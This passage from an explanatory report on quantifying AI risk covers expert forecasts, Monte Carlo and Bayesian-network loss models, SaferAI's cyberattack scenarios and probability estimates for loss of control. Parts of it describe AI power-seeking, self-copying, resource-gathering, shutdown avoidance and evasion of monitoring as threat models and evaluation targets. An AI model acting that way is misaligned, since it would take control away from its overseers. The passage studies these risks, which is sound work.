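A later experiment tested this directly. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. After eight weeks, 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five people) had completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of the AI group (about four people). With so few people finishing, the difference could easily be due to chance.

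Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict these results:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but were furthest from the truth, mainly because they overestimated novices in general. The gap between their two medians was 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' 8. The groups were small, so the differences between them are also uncertain.

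Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a test of virology knowledge, then overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. If experts chose the 1.5% figure because they assumed that an AI with such a test score would also make novices much more capable, it was probably too high for mid-2025 models. Later models may help more, and the trial didn't test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

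The same survey shows how weighting by accuracy might change a risk estimate. Parry and colleagues ranked the participants on 12 questions whose answers had become known and selected the best 15, who included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. These 15 gave a median probability of 0.18% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, compared with 0.3% for all participants. That difference is small compared with the disagreement within the full sample, where the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Accuracy in predicting a laboratory trial may also have little to do with accuracy in predicting an epidemic.

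### A survey of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these surveys and the hardest to interpret. It reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, run between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to AI pursuing its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years.

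The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of being catastrophic if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, both fell to about 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%. The description of the precautions was deliberately short, so experts may have imagined very different policies.

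An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a worldwide collapse of democracy or a global loss of privacy. The 21.0% is therefore not the chance that AI-assisted weapons kill a million people. The researchers raised the financial cutoff from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some existing harms cost more than that each year. Even with the higher cutoff, an expert could rate cybercrime catastrophic without any single disaster, by adding up five years of losses at $20 billion a year.

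The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because one event could count under several categories. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't work when the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for an overall chance, and they warn readers not to infer one.

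The two surveys measured different things, so these figures are not directly comparable with the much lower epidemic forecasts. An annual chance of 1.5% is about 7% over five years, and it applies to one kind of event, whereas the 21.0% covers many. The epidemic survey reported medians and the Delphi study reported means, which a few very worried experts can raise. The samples may also differ. Some of the 272 nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts. They also note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

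### What agreement between experts shows

When experts agree after a discussion, they are more likely to have understood the question in the same way and considered the same evidence. A second panel of similar people would then probably give a similar answer. Agreement doesn't show that the answer is right, though, because experts can share a mistake. They read the same papers and start from the same baseline, and in a discussion they may follow the most confident speaker. The two members of Group B whose answers counted for the hardest Cybench task both said 38%. If only their group had met, the pilot would have shown perfect agreement on a number about half of Group A's.

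Adding more experts doesn't remove errors that they share. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average of n experts has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If we assume a correlation of 0.5 for illustration, a panel of nine has an error of 0.75σ and a panel of 272 has an error of 0.71σ, so the larger panel is hardly more accurate. For the same reason, the truth could easily lie outside the Delphi study's confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% around the 21.0% average for weapons and cyberattacks. The study's confidence intervals show how much an average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not the uncertainty about the risk.

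Agreement means more when it follows new evidence. After Parry and colleagues told participants the results of the laboratory trial, the median forecast of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved closer together. But participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so the survey can't show how much of the convergence came from the trial and how much from a wish not to stand out. Showing half of them only the trial results would have separated the two effects.

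An analyst can learn more from experts' disagreement than from an average that hides it. For the hardest Cybench task, the combined estimate was 58%, which none of the five experts gave. Publishing 38% and 72% with the argument for each would be more informative, because the arguments show what needs testing. Testing whether criminals with ordinary skills can use a model to build malware that works in a real network would do more to settle the estimate than asking a larger panel.

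## How are separate estimates combined into a distribution of losses?

Experts who estimate an attack step by step give a range for each step, but a company or regulator needs to know the total loss. Multiplying the experts' best guesses gives a single figure, which leaves out the uncertainty and is often too low. Analysts therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor from the expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to find how the total varies.

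### From ranges to a simulation

The extortion case from earlier, in which criminal groups make 100 attempts a year, can serve as an example. (All its figures are invented.) Suppose an expert thinks the criminals' chance of reaching a company's files is most likely 25%, and is 90% confident that it lies between 10% and 55%. The computer needs a full distribution to draw from. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. Its height at x is proportional to

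x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1)

The analyst adjusts α and β until the curve matches the expert's answers. Here, α = 3 and β = 7 fit almost exactly. The most likely value is (α − 1)/(α + β − 2) = 25%, but the mean is α/(α + β) = 30%, because the range extends further above the best guess than below it.

Losses and numbers of attackers aren't confined to values between 0 and 1. For these, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched to run from a lowest value a to a highest value b. If the most likely value is m, the mean is

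(a + 4m + b) / 6

A loss that is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $9 million therefore has a mean of $3 million.

| Factor | Most likely | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 50% | 25–75% | 50% |
| Reach the files | 25% | 10–55% | 30% |
| Persuade the company to pay | 40% | 20–65% | 42% |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $1–9 million | $3 million |

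The ranges for the three steps are 90% ranges, and the range for the loss covers every possible value. Here are three draws that the computer might make:

| Get in | Reach files | Get paid | Loss per success | Annual loss from 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 19% | 36% | $2.4 million | $6.9 million |
| 61% | 34% | 45% | $3.1 million | $28.9 million |
| 48% | 27% | 31% | $1.6 million | $6.4 million |

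After many draws, the mean settles at about $19 million. The median is about $14 million, and 90% of the draws lie between about $3 million and $50 million. Multiplying the best guesses gives only $10 million. To plot a loss exceedance curve, the analyst calculates the share of draws above each amount. About 65% of the draws exceed $10 million, 34% exceed $20 million and 5% exceed $50 million.

Extra draws reduce the simulation's sampling error, but they don't correct errors in the ranges it draws from. A run of 100,000 draws will include about 1,000 cases of a one-in-100 outcome, but it has a 90% chance of missing a one-in-a-million outcome.

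When several experts give estimates, the analyst also has to decide how to combine them. Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random for each draw and use that expert's ranges for every factor. Suppose an attack requires three steps, and one expert gives each step a 20% chance of success while another gives each step 80%. Using one expert per draw gives the attack an average success chance of 26%. Choosing an expert separately for each step would lower the average to 12.5%, because a draw would rarely use the more worried expert's estimates for all three steps.

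### An average year and an actual year

The simulation so far covers only epistemic uncertainty. Each draw gives the average annual loss that would follow if its values were correct, but the loss in any one year also depends on luck. Even if each attempt were known to have exactly a 5% chance of success, 100 attempts a year would lead to ten or more successes in about one year in 35. To include this variation, the analyst needs a second stage that simulates, for each draw, which attempts succeed and how much loss each success causes.

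Murray and colleagues leave out the second stage for simplicity, so their results show how uncertain the average annual loss is. The range of that average may be close to the range of actual annual losses for a common crime, but the two are very different for a rare catastrophe. A one-in-1,000 annual chance of losing $10 billion has an average loss of $10 million a year, but the loss in any actual year would be either zero or $10 billion.

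### Required steps and alternative routes

If an attack needs every step to succeed, the chance of success is the product

P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. If any one of several independent routes is enough and the attacker can try them all, the chance is

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

For example, criminals with a 30% chance of getting in by phishing and a 20% chance of getting in through a software flaw have a 44% chance of getting in by at least one route. If trying one route rules out the other, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the company, their chance is an average of 30% and 20%, weighted by how often they choose each route.

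Routes often share later steps. If the criminals must then reach the files, and have a 25% chance of doing so, the attack succeeds 0.44 × 0.25 = 11% of the time. An analyst who worked out each complete route (7.5% and 5%) and then combined them would get 12.1%, because this method counts the shared step as two independent chances. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps only once.

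### When steps succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has three required steps and each has a 10% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has a 0.1% chance of success. If they always succeed or fail together, it has a 10% chance. The separate 10% estimates aren't enough to determine which figure is right.

In reality, the steps might be related through a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill. A Bayesian network represents this with a node for skill and an arrow from it to each step. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled, and that skilled attackers have an 82% chance at each step while the others have 2%. Each step still has a 10% chance overall, since 0.1 × 82% + 0.9 × 2% = 10%. But the chance of succeeding at all three is

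0.1 × 0.82³ + 0.9 × 0.02³ = 5.5%

| Relationship between the steps | All three required | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 27% |
| Shared cause (skill) | 5.5% | 15% |
| Always succeed or fail together | 10% | 10% |

Assuming independence therefore underestimates the risk when every step is required, but overestimates it when the steps are alternative routes. It also underestimates the risk when the same mistake can disable several safeguards. If a company has three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, assuming independence puts the chance of all three failing together at 0.1%, when it could be as high as 10%.

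The network can also incorporate evidence. When an attacker gets past the first step, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 10% to 82%, and the chance of passing the second step rises from 10% to 68%. This is why Murray and colleagues ask experts to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. In this example, an expert who does so will estimate 10%, 68% and 82% for the three steps, and the product will be about right. An expert who forgets this assumption and answers 10% for each step will underestimate the risk by a factor of 55.

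*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set limits on cyber risk. It points out that some models based on FAIR, an established method for quantifying companies' cyber risk, treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated. Bayesian networks can represent stronger connections, but they soon become unwieldy as causes are added. A step with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations of causes, and without simplifying assumptions someone has to estimate a probability for each.

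SaferAI's cyber models are also Bayesian networks, but they leave out many connections. An AI model's benchmark score is a shared cause of several steps, but the number of attackers doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's post about the work, objected that attacks could multiply once they became profitable, and that companies would improve their defences as losses rose. SaferAI agreed that leaving out these effects was a weakness. It could have used copulas, functions that make separate distributions rise and fall together by a chosen amount. But experts would then have had to estimate the strength of each connection, and SaferAI wasn't sure that poor estimates would be better than none.

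The commenter suspected that experts would give more accurate estimates if asked directly for the total loss, because they would take such effects into account. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different attack. It hopes to try both approaches and use the direct estimates to check the detailed ones. That seems sensible, since a large gap between the two could reveal a missing connection.

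Shared errors can also affect many scenarios at once. If testers fail to draw out an AI model's full ability, every estimate that relies on its test score may be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other factor in a network that included it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes the same kind of simulation for biological attacks, multiplying uncertain estimates for each stage. There are far fewer past incidents than in cybersecurity, so experts would have to supply most of the ranges and judge how the stages are connected.

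### Why the tail can dominate the average

Suppose a risk has a 99% chance of costing $1 million and a 1% chance of costing $10 billion. The median loss is $1 million, but the mean is

0.99 × $1 million + 0.01 × $10 billion = about $101 million

Almost all of the mean comes from the rare outcome. The 5th and 95th percentiles are both $1 million, so reporting only the median and a 90% range would make the loss look certain.

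Analysts usually don't know the size of the tail, and they can learn little about it from ordinary losses. Suppose a company's records show a median loss of $1 million per attack, with one attack in ten costing more than $4 million. Two common distributions, the lognormal and the Pareto, fit both figures exactly. In the lognormal, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. In the Pareto, the probability of exceeding a loss falls by the same factor each time the loss doubles.

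| | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of more than $4 million | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of more than $10 million | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Chance of more than $1 billion | 1 in 12 billion | 1 in 6,000 |
| Mean loss | $1.8 million | $4.0 million |

In records of 50 attacks, the company would expect about one loss above $10 million under the lognormal and about two under the Pareto, so it could hardly tell which distribution was right. But a $1 billion loss is about two million times more likely under the Pareto. An analyst who picks the lognormal because it fits typical losses is therefore treating catastrophe as almost impossible without any evidence about losses that large.

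A PERT distribution is stricter still because it cannot produce a loss above its upper limit. In the extortion simulation, no successful attack can cost more than $9 million. Murray and colleagues chose bounded distributions to prevent impossible values, but a bound based on ordinary attacks also excludes possible disasters. They acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total when losses have a heavy tail, because they ask experts how uncertain the average is, not how far individual losses could depart from it. They recommend modelling the tail separately.

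For the extortion case, that would mean keeping the $1–9 million range for ordinary attacks and adding a scenario in which an attack spreads through a shared software supplier. With an annual probability of 0.1% and a loss of $10 billion, this scenario would raise the expected loss from $19 million to $29 million a year. It would barely change the median, but the loss exceedance curve for an actual year would stay at about 0.1% up to $10 billion instead of dropping to zero after the ordinary losses.

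It is therefore useful to ask experts about the tail as well as the average. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* did this for worms, which are programs that spread from one computer to another. Experts made estimates with and without the relevant AI capability being widely available. With it, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times as high, and their median estimate of expected annual damage was two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars. A regulator worried about disasters might care more about the chance of extreme damage, while an insurer setting average premiums might care more about expected annual damage.

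### Nine models of cyberattacks

In December 2025, SaferAI researchers published results for nine cyberattack scenarios, using the method described above:

| Attackers | Attack |
|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing, then changing the payment details on a real invoice |
| One to three criminals | Using bought passwords to steal data and demand money |
| One to three criminals | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals |
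| About ten professionals | Flooding a company's systems with traffic |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a small company |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a large company |
| Leading state-level hackers | Causing a power cut at a regional electricity company |
| Leading state-level hackers | Causing a power cut at a multi-state electricity company |
| A top state's best hackers | Stealing missile and aircraft designs |

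The researchers compared a baseline without useful AI with two levels of AI capability. The lower level represented the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The higher level represented AI that could solve the hardest tasks they used from both benchmarks. Models have improved so much since then that the higher level is probably now the better guide, at least for steps that depend on Cybench.

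At the lower level, AI raised the estimated risk in most scenarios, with the largest increase in the phishing attack on invoices. The experts, simulated by a language model in all but one scenario, thought AI was already good at researching victims and writing personal messages. They thought it gave little help with attacks on large electricity companies, because current models couldn't assist with sophisticated exploits, but they expected this to change at the higher level.

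For ransomware against small companies, the simulation based on these artificial experts gave the following results. Each cell shows the most likely value, then the 5th and 95th percentiles:

| | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
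| Annual loss | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The most likely loss almost doubles, but the uncertainty at either level is much larger than that. At the lower level, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th.

A fair comparison of losses also has to use the same statistic for both estimates. In a working document, the researchers multiplied their best guesses for the baseline and got a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of $102 million a year. The $103 million in the table is instead the peak of a skewed distribution whose mean is probably much higher, so the small gap between the two figures doesn't show that AI added almost nothing.

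Human experts also assessed this scenario, and their estimates had a heavier tail. At least three-quarters of the draws from their distribution fell below its mean. The tail grew as the assumed AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had seen such systems in use.

### What drove the increases

The researchers divided an increase in expected loss among the factors in proportion to the logarithm of the multiple by which each factor rose. In the earlier extortion case, AI raised the chance of success from 5% to 7%, or 1.4 times, and doubled the number of attempts, so the expected loss rose 2.8 times. Since ln 1.4 is 0.34 and ln 2 is 0.69, a third of the increase comes from greater success and two-thirds from more attempts. Using logarithms avoids the problem that the separate dollar increases don't sum to the total. Greater success alone adds $4 million and more attempts alone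 add $10 million, but both together add $18 million.

The most important factor varied across the nine models. It was never the number of attempts per attacker, which is surprising because saving time is one of the most obvious ways AI could help criminals. The explanations in the simulated experts' responses were that more attacks would attract the police and that criminals lacked the infrastructure for them. These limits are plausible, but they come from a language model's output, not from data on criminals.

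The most influential steps of an attack were usually getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, moving to other machines and causing the final damage. In the ransomware scenario that human experts assessed, the AI of October 2025 raised the success rate mainly by helping attackers gain administrator rights. Moving between machines then became the harder of those two steps. With more capable AI, the gains were spread more evenly across the steps. A defender who strengthened only the step where AI helps most today might therefore have to shift resources later.

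No single factor explained most of the uncertainty in the totals, so better data on the number of criminals, for example, would still leave a wide range.

### Why the estimate fell in two scenarios

The two scenarios mentioned earlier, in which AI at the lower capability level reduced the estimated risk, were ransomware against large companies and the theft of missile and aircraft designs. The estimates fell partly because the simulated experts predicted that current AI tools would hinder attackers, though they also predicted that a top state's hackers could probably limit this hindrance. In the design-theft scenario, all four main factors fell. Because the factors are multiplied together, even a 10% fall in each would reduce the total by 34%.

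The other cause was that the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline's. Suppose, for example, that the baseline loss from an attack is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $20 million. The PERT mean is $4.1 million. A simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely loss to $1.2 million, but gives a range of $0.5 million to $3 million. The mean falls to $1.4 million, so in the model AI appears to reduce the expected loss by two-thirds, even though the expert thought AI would make a typical attack worse.

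An analyst could avoid this problem by asking how much AI changes each factor and applying the answer to the whole baseline distribution. A 20% increase would then raise the mean from $4.1 million to $4.9 million and keep the long tail.

### How the results may be used

SaferAI describes the results as illustrative, not as forecasts. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the estimates "should not be used directly for decision-making without further validation". The researchers think the results can still help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first.

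The narrowed ranges lowered the average most in scenarios whose baseline had a long upper tail. Comparisons between scenarios are often more reliable than totals because an error that affects every scenario equally cancels out, but this one was uneven. A ranking based on these results could therefore put espionage near the bottom partly because of how a language model writes ranges. Before using such a ranking, a defender should check whether it stays the same when every scenario keeps its baseline tail.

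## What can be estimated where no comparable harm has happened?

Even an empty record says something about a risk. Suppose a disaster hasn't happened in 50 years and its chance was the same in each of them. A chance of 6% a year is then hard to believe, because it would produce such a long quiet spell less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. For n years without an event, it is the value of p that solves

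(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n when n is large. Lowering the bound to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 quiet years.

The bound is not an estimate of the risk. Fifty years without an event would be expected if the true chance were 0.001% a year, and would not be very surprising if it were 2%. To get a single figure, an analyst has to assume something about the chance before looking at the record. If the analyst assumes every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average after n years without an event is 1/(n + 2), which is 1.9% a year when n is 50. Another standard assumption, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 100%, gives 1.0%. An analyst who started out confident that the chance was one in a million would barely change that estimate.

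Physicists have sometimes used natural events to put a limit on the risk of an experiment. When critics feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, scientists at the European laboratory CERN replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* calls it naive to conclude from such limits that an experiment is safe enough, and predicts that the argument would meet much stronger resistance today. Advanced AI has no comparable natural record from which to estimate its risk.

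### When the years are not comparable

The 6% bound depends on the chance staying the same each year, which is a poor assumption for AI. Suppose instead that the rate of some AI disaster has doubled every year. Fifty years then contain about as much risk as two years at the latest rate, so the upper bound for the latest year is 78%. If AI systems capable of the disaster have existed for just one year, the bound is 95%. If none exists yet, the record can't rule out any probability.

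Loss of control is close to this last case. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines it as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. It judged that the AI of the time wasn't capable enough for this, and noted that experts disagreed about how likely it was later. If that judgement was right, the years up to mid-2025 contain no trials. AI has become much more capable since, so later months may count as trials, but there are few of them.

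Loss of control also has no baseline without AI for analysts to start from, as cyberattacks do. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a compound Poisson process, a model from insurance in which disasters arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a random loss. The model produces a distribution of total losses, but analysts first have to estimate the average rate and the distribution of losses per disaster.

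Tests can at least rank AI models by risk. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines measures of models' motives, abilities and evasion of monitoring into a score. The score correlated strongly (0.84) with failures in contained simulations, but it is not a probability of losing control in the real world.

### From judgements to a likelihood

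Francesca Gomez, who had worked on risk in financial services, tried to convert scores into probabilities with a Monte Carlo simulation. Its inputs are judgements about dangerous capabilities and about safeguards. Those about capabilities, such as persuasion and self-proliferation, take the form "I am x% confident that there is a y–z% probability of this capability emerging". Those about safeguards give a range for the likelihood that a safety claim is true. Gomez took the capability ranges from Google DeepMind's evaluations of its Gemini 1.0 models, but chose the confidence levels and all the safeguard figures for illustration.

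Each capability and each safeguard also gets a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it matters to loss of control. In each of 10,000 runs, the computer draws a value for every input, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results. This gives a total D for capabilities and a total R for protective measures. An S-shaped function then converts the difference into a probability:

Risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(D − R − T)))

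The threshold T is the value of D − R at which the risk reaches 50%, and k sets how steeply the risk rises around it. Gomez ran the simulation twice, the second time with higher capabilities and the same safeguards:

| Probability of losing control, per AI model deployed | Lowest run | Median | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities at the time | 1 in 570 million | 1 in 61 million | 1 in 6.8 million |
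| Higher capabilities | 1.2% | 14.5% | 81% |

The first row looks remarkably reassuring, but it depends almost entirely on k. In this formula, halving k replaces the odds with their square root, and doubling k squares them. The medians would change as follows:

| | Capabilities at the time | Higher capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Half the k | 1 in 7,800 | 29% |
| Original k | 1 in 61 million | 14.5% |
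| Twice the k | 1 in 3.7 quadrillion | 2.8% |

Halving k therefore makes the first estimate almost 8,000 times as large. The simulation's 10,000 runs vary the capabilities and safeguards but keep k, T and the weights fixed, so the highest estimate is only 83 times the lowest, and the range leaves out the largest source of uncertainty.

Better data on capabilities wouldn't solve this, because to find k an analyst would need to know how often AI systems with a given gap between capabilities and safeguards had escaped control, and none has. Adding the scores also lets a safeguard against one danger cancel out a different danger. Gomez acknowledges that the relationships are too simple, and suggests using experts' estimates and a Bayesian network to improve them. As it stands, the conversion shows that the second set of judgements is more worrying than the first, which was already clear from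 the inputs.

### A chain of claims

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, from AI that seeks power against its developers' intentions. Carlsmith split it into six claims about the period up to 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* lists them:

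| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic position | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building versions that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do great harm, such as over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
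| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

These figures are as subjective as Gomez's, but each one refers to a claim that could turn out true or false, so no k is needed to convert a score into a probability. Readers can also apply new evidence to the specific claim it affects. For example, a reader who thinks that today's AI agents already satisfy the first two claims can set both to 100%, which raises the product to 9.9%. Its closeness to the 14.5% in Gomez's second run means little, because the 9.9% covers all AI up to 2070 and the 14.5% covers one deployed model with invented capabilities.

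Other people's answers to the same six questions vary widely. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article that turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, gives a median estimate of 9.15% among AI safety researchers who reviewed his report. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arrived at 77%.

The article also replaces each of the six probabilities with a range. As the ranges widen, the median result falls from Carlsmith's 5% to about 0.75%. This fall comes from using the median and doesn't mean that people are safer when they know less, as a smaller case shows. Suppose a catastrophe needs two independent steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with even odds. The product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. Its median is 9%, but its mean is 25%, the same as if both steps had a probability of 50%. If instead two things must both go right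 to *prevent* the catastrophe, the same ranges give a median risk of 91% and a mean of 75%. More uncertainty therefore lowers the median in the first case and raises it in the second, but doesn't change the mean. The mean is the one to use for the overall probability of catastrophe.

It is harder to tell which version describes AI. Soares thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive, in which case a list of things that must go wrong will understate the danger. But people have often got through earlier threats without meeting anyone's list of conditions for success, so a list of things that must go right could overstate it. Arithmetic can't determine which version is correct, so an analyst who isn't sure should try both.

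### Forecasts that discussion did not reconcile

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, sceptics put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or collapse by 2100 at 0.1%, and people who were concerned put it at 25%. Collapse meant that the world's population stayed below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The two figures are much cited as estimates of extinction alone.

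The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned people with knowledge of the field. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
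|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the discussions | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Discussion barely narrowed the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the stronger response to AI from governments and the public after GPT-4's release, rather than the discussion. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. Both also expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. They disagreed more about how fast the world can change, and they treated different precedents as comparable. Sceptics started from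 the observation that big changes are usually slow, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species.

The researchers also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the groups closer to agreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI model could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

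Rosenberg and colleagues picked people *because* they disagreed, so the 250-fold gap doesn't show how far experts in general differ. A survey of 1,321 AI researchers gives a better idea. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no date specified, was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgements, because the models probably learned from the same human writing, including published surveys.

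Past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited the sceptics from its 2022 tournament. In that tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI then made on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This counts somewhat against the sceptics' judgement of how fast AI advances. Across all 38 questions with known answers, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the better forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long run.

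The pace of AI progress explains some of the variation in estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in mid-2026 another expert panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Publishing the two figures separately is more useful than blending them, because by 2030 everyone will know which one applies.

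Some of these estimates come without a method. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected, in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Ten years of survival would indeed be weak evidence against a 10% forecast, because that forecast gives survival a 90% chance. The objection applies less to a chain of claims like Carlsmith's, because some of the early claims will be settled long before any catastrophe.

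### Belief and Plausibility

An expert who says "25%" may have strong evidence that the chance is one in four, or almost no evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability does not show this difference, and proposes reporting two other quantities from Dempster–Shafer theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against the claim.

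In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. The Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, since only one side certainly has one. The Plausibility is 4/6, since all three unseen sides might have stars too. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

For a catastrophe, Lohn writes the evidence as a triplet [C, N, I] of certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). Two very different triplets then give the same probability:

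| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

More research would be pointless in the first case because there is nothing left to learn, but in the second it could change the estimate completely. Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differed only in how strong they thought the evidence against it was. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the participants for triplets, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest different Beliefs.

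The match between the two triplets depends on the rule C/(C + N), which assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part. In the second triplet, the rule applies the ratio from the known 0.4% to the unknown 99.6%. Splitting the unknown part equally between "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" is just as natural, and would give 25% for the first triplet but 49.9% for the second. For the die, it would give 42% instead of 33%.

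Combining experts is less settled still. Lohn takes two who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe, and the result depends on what their remaining 85% and 80% mean, and on how the analyst handles conflict between them:

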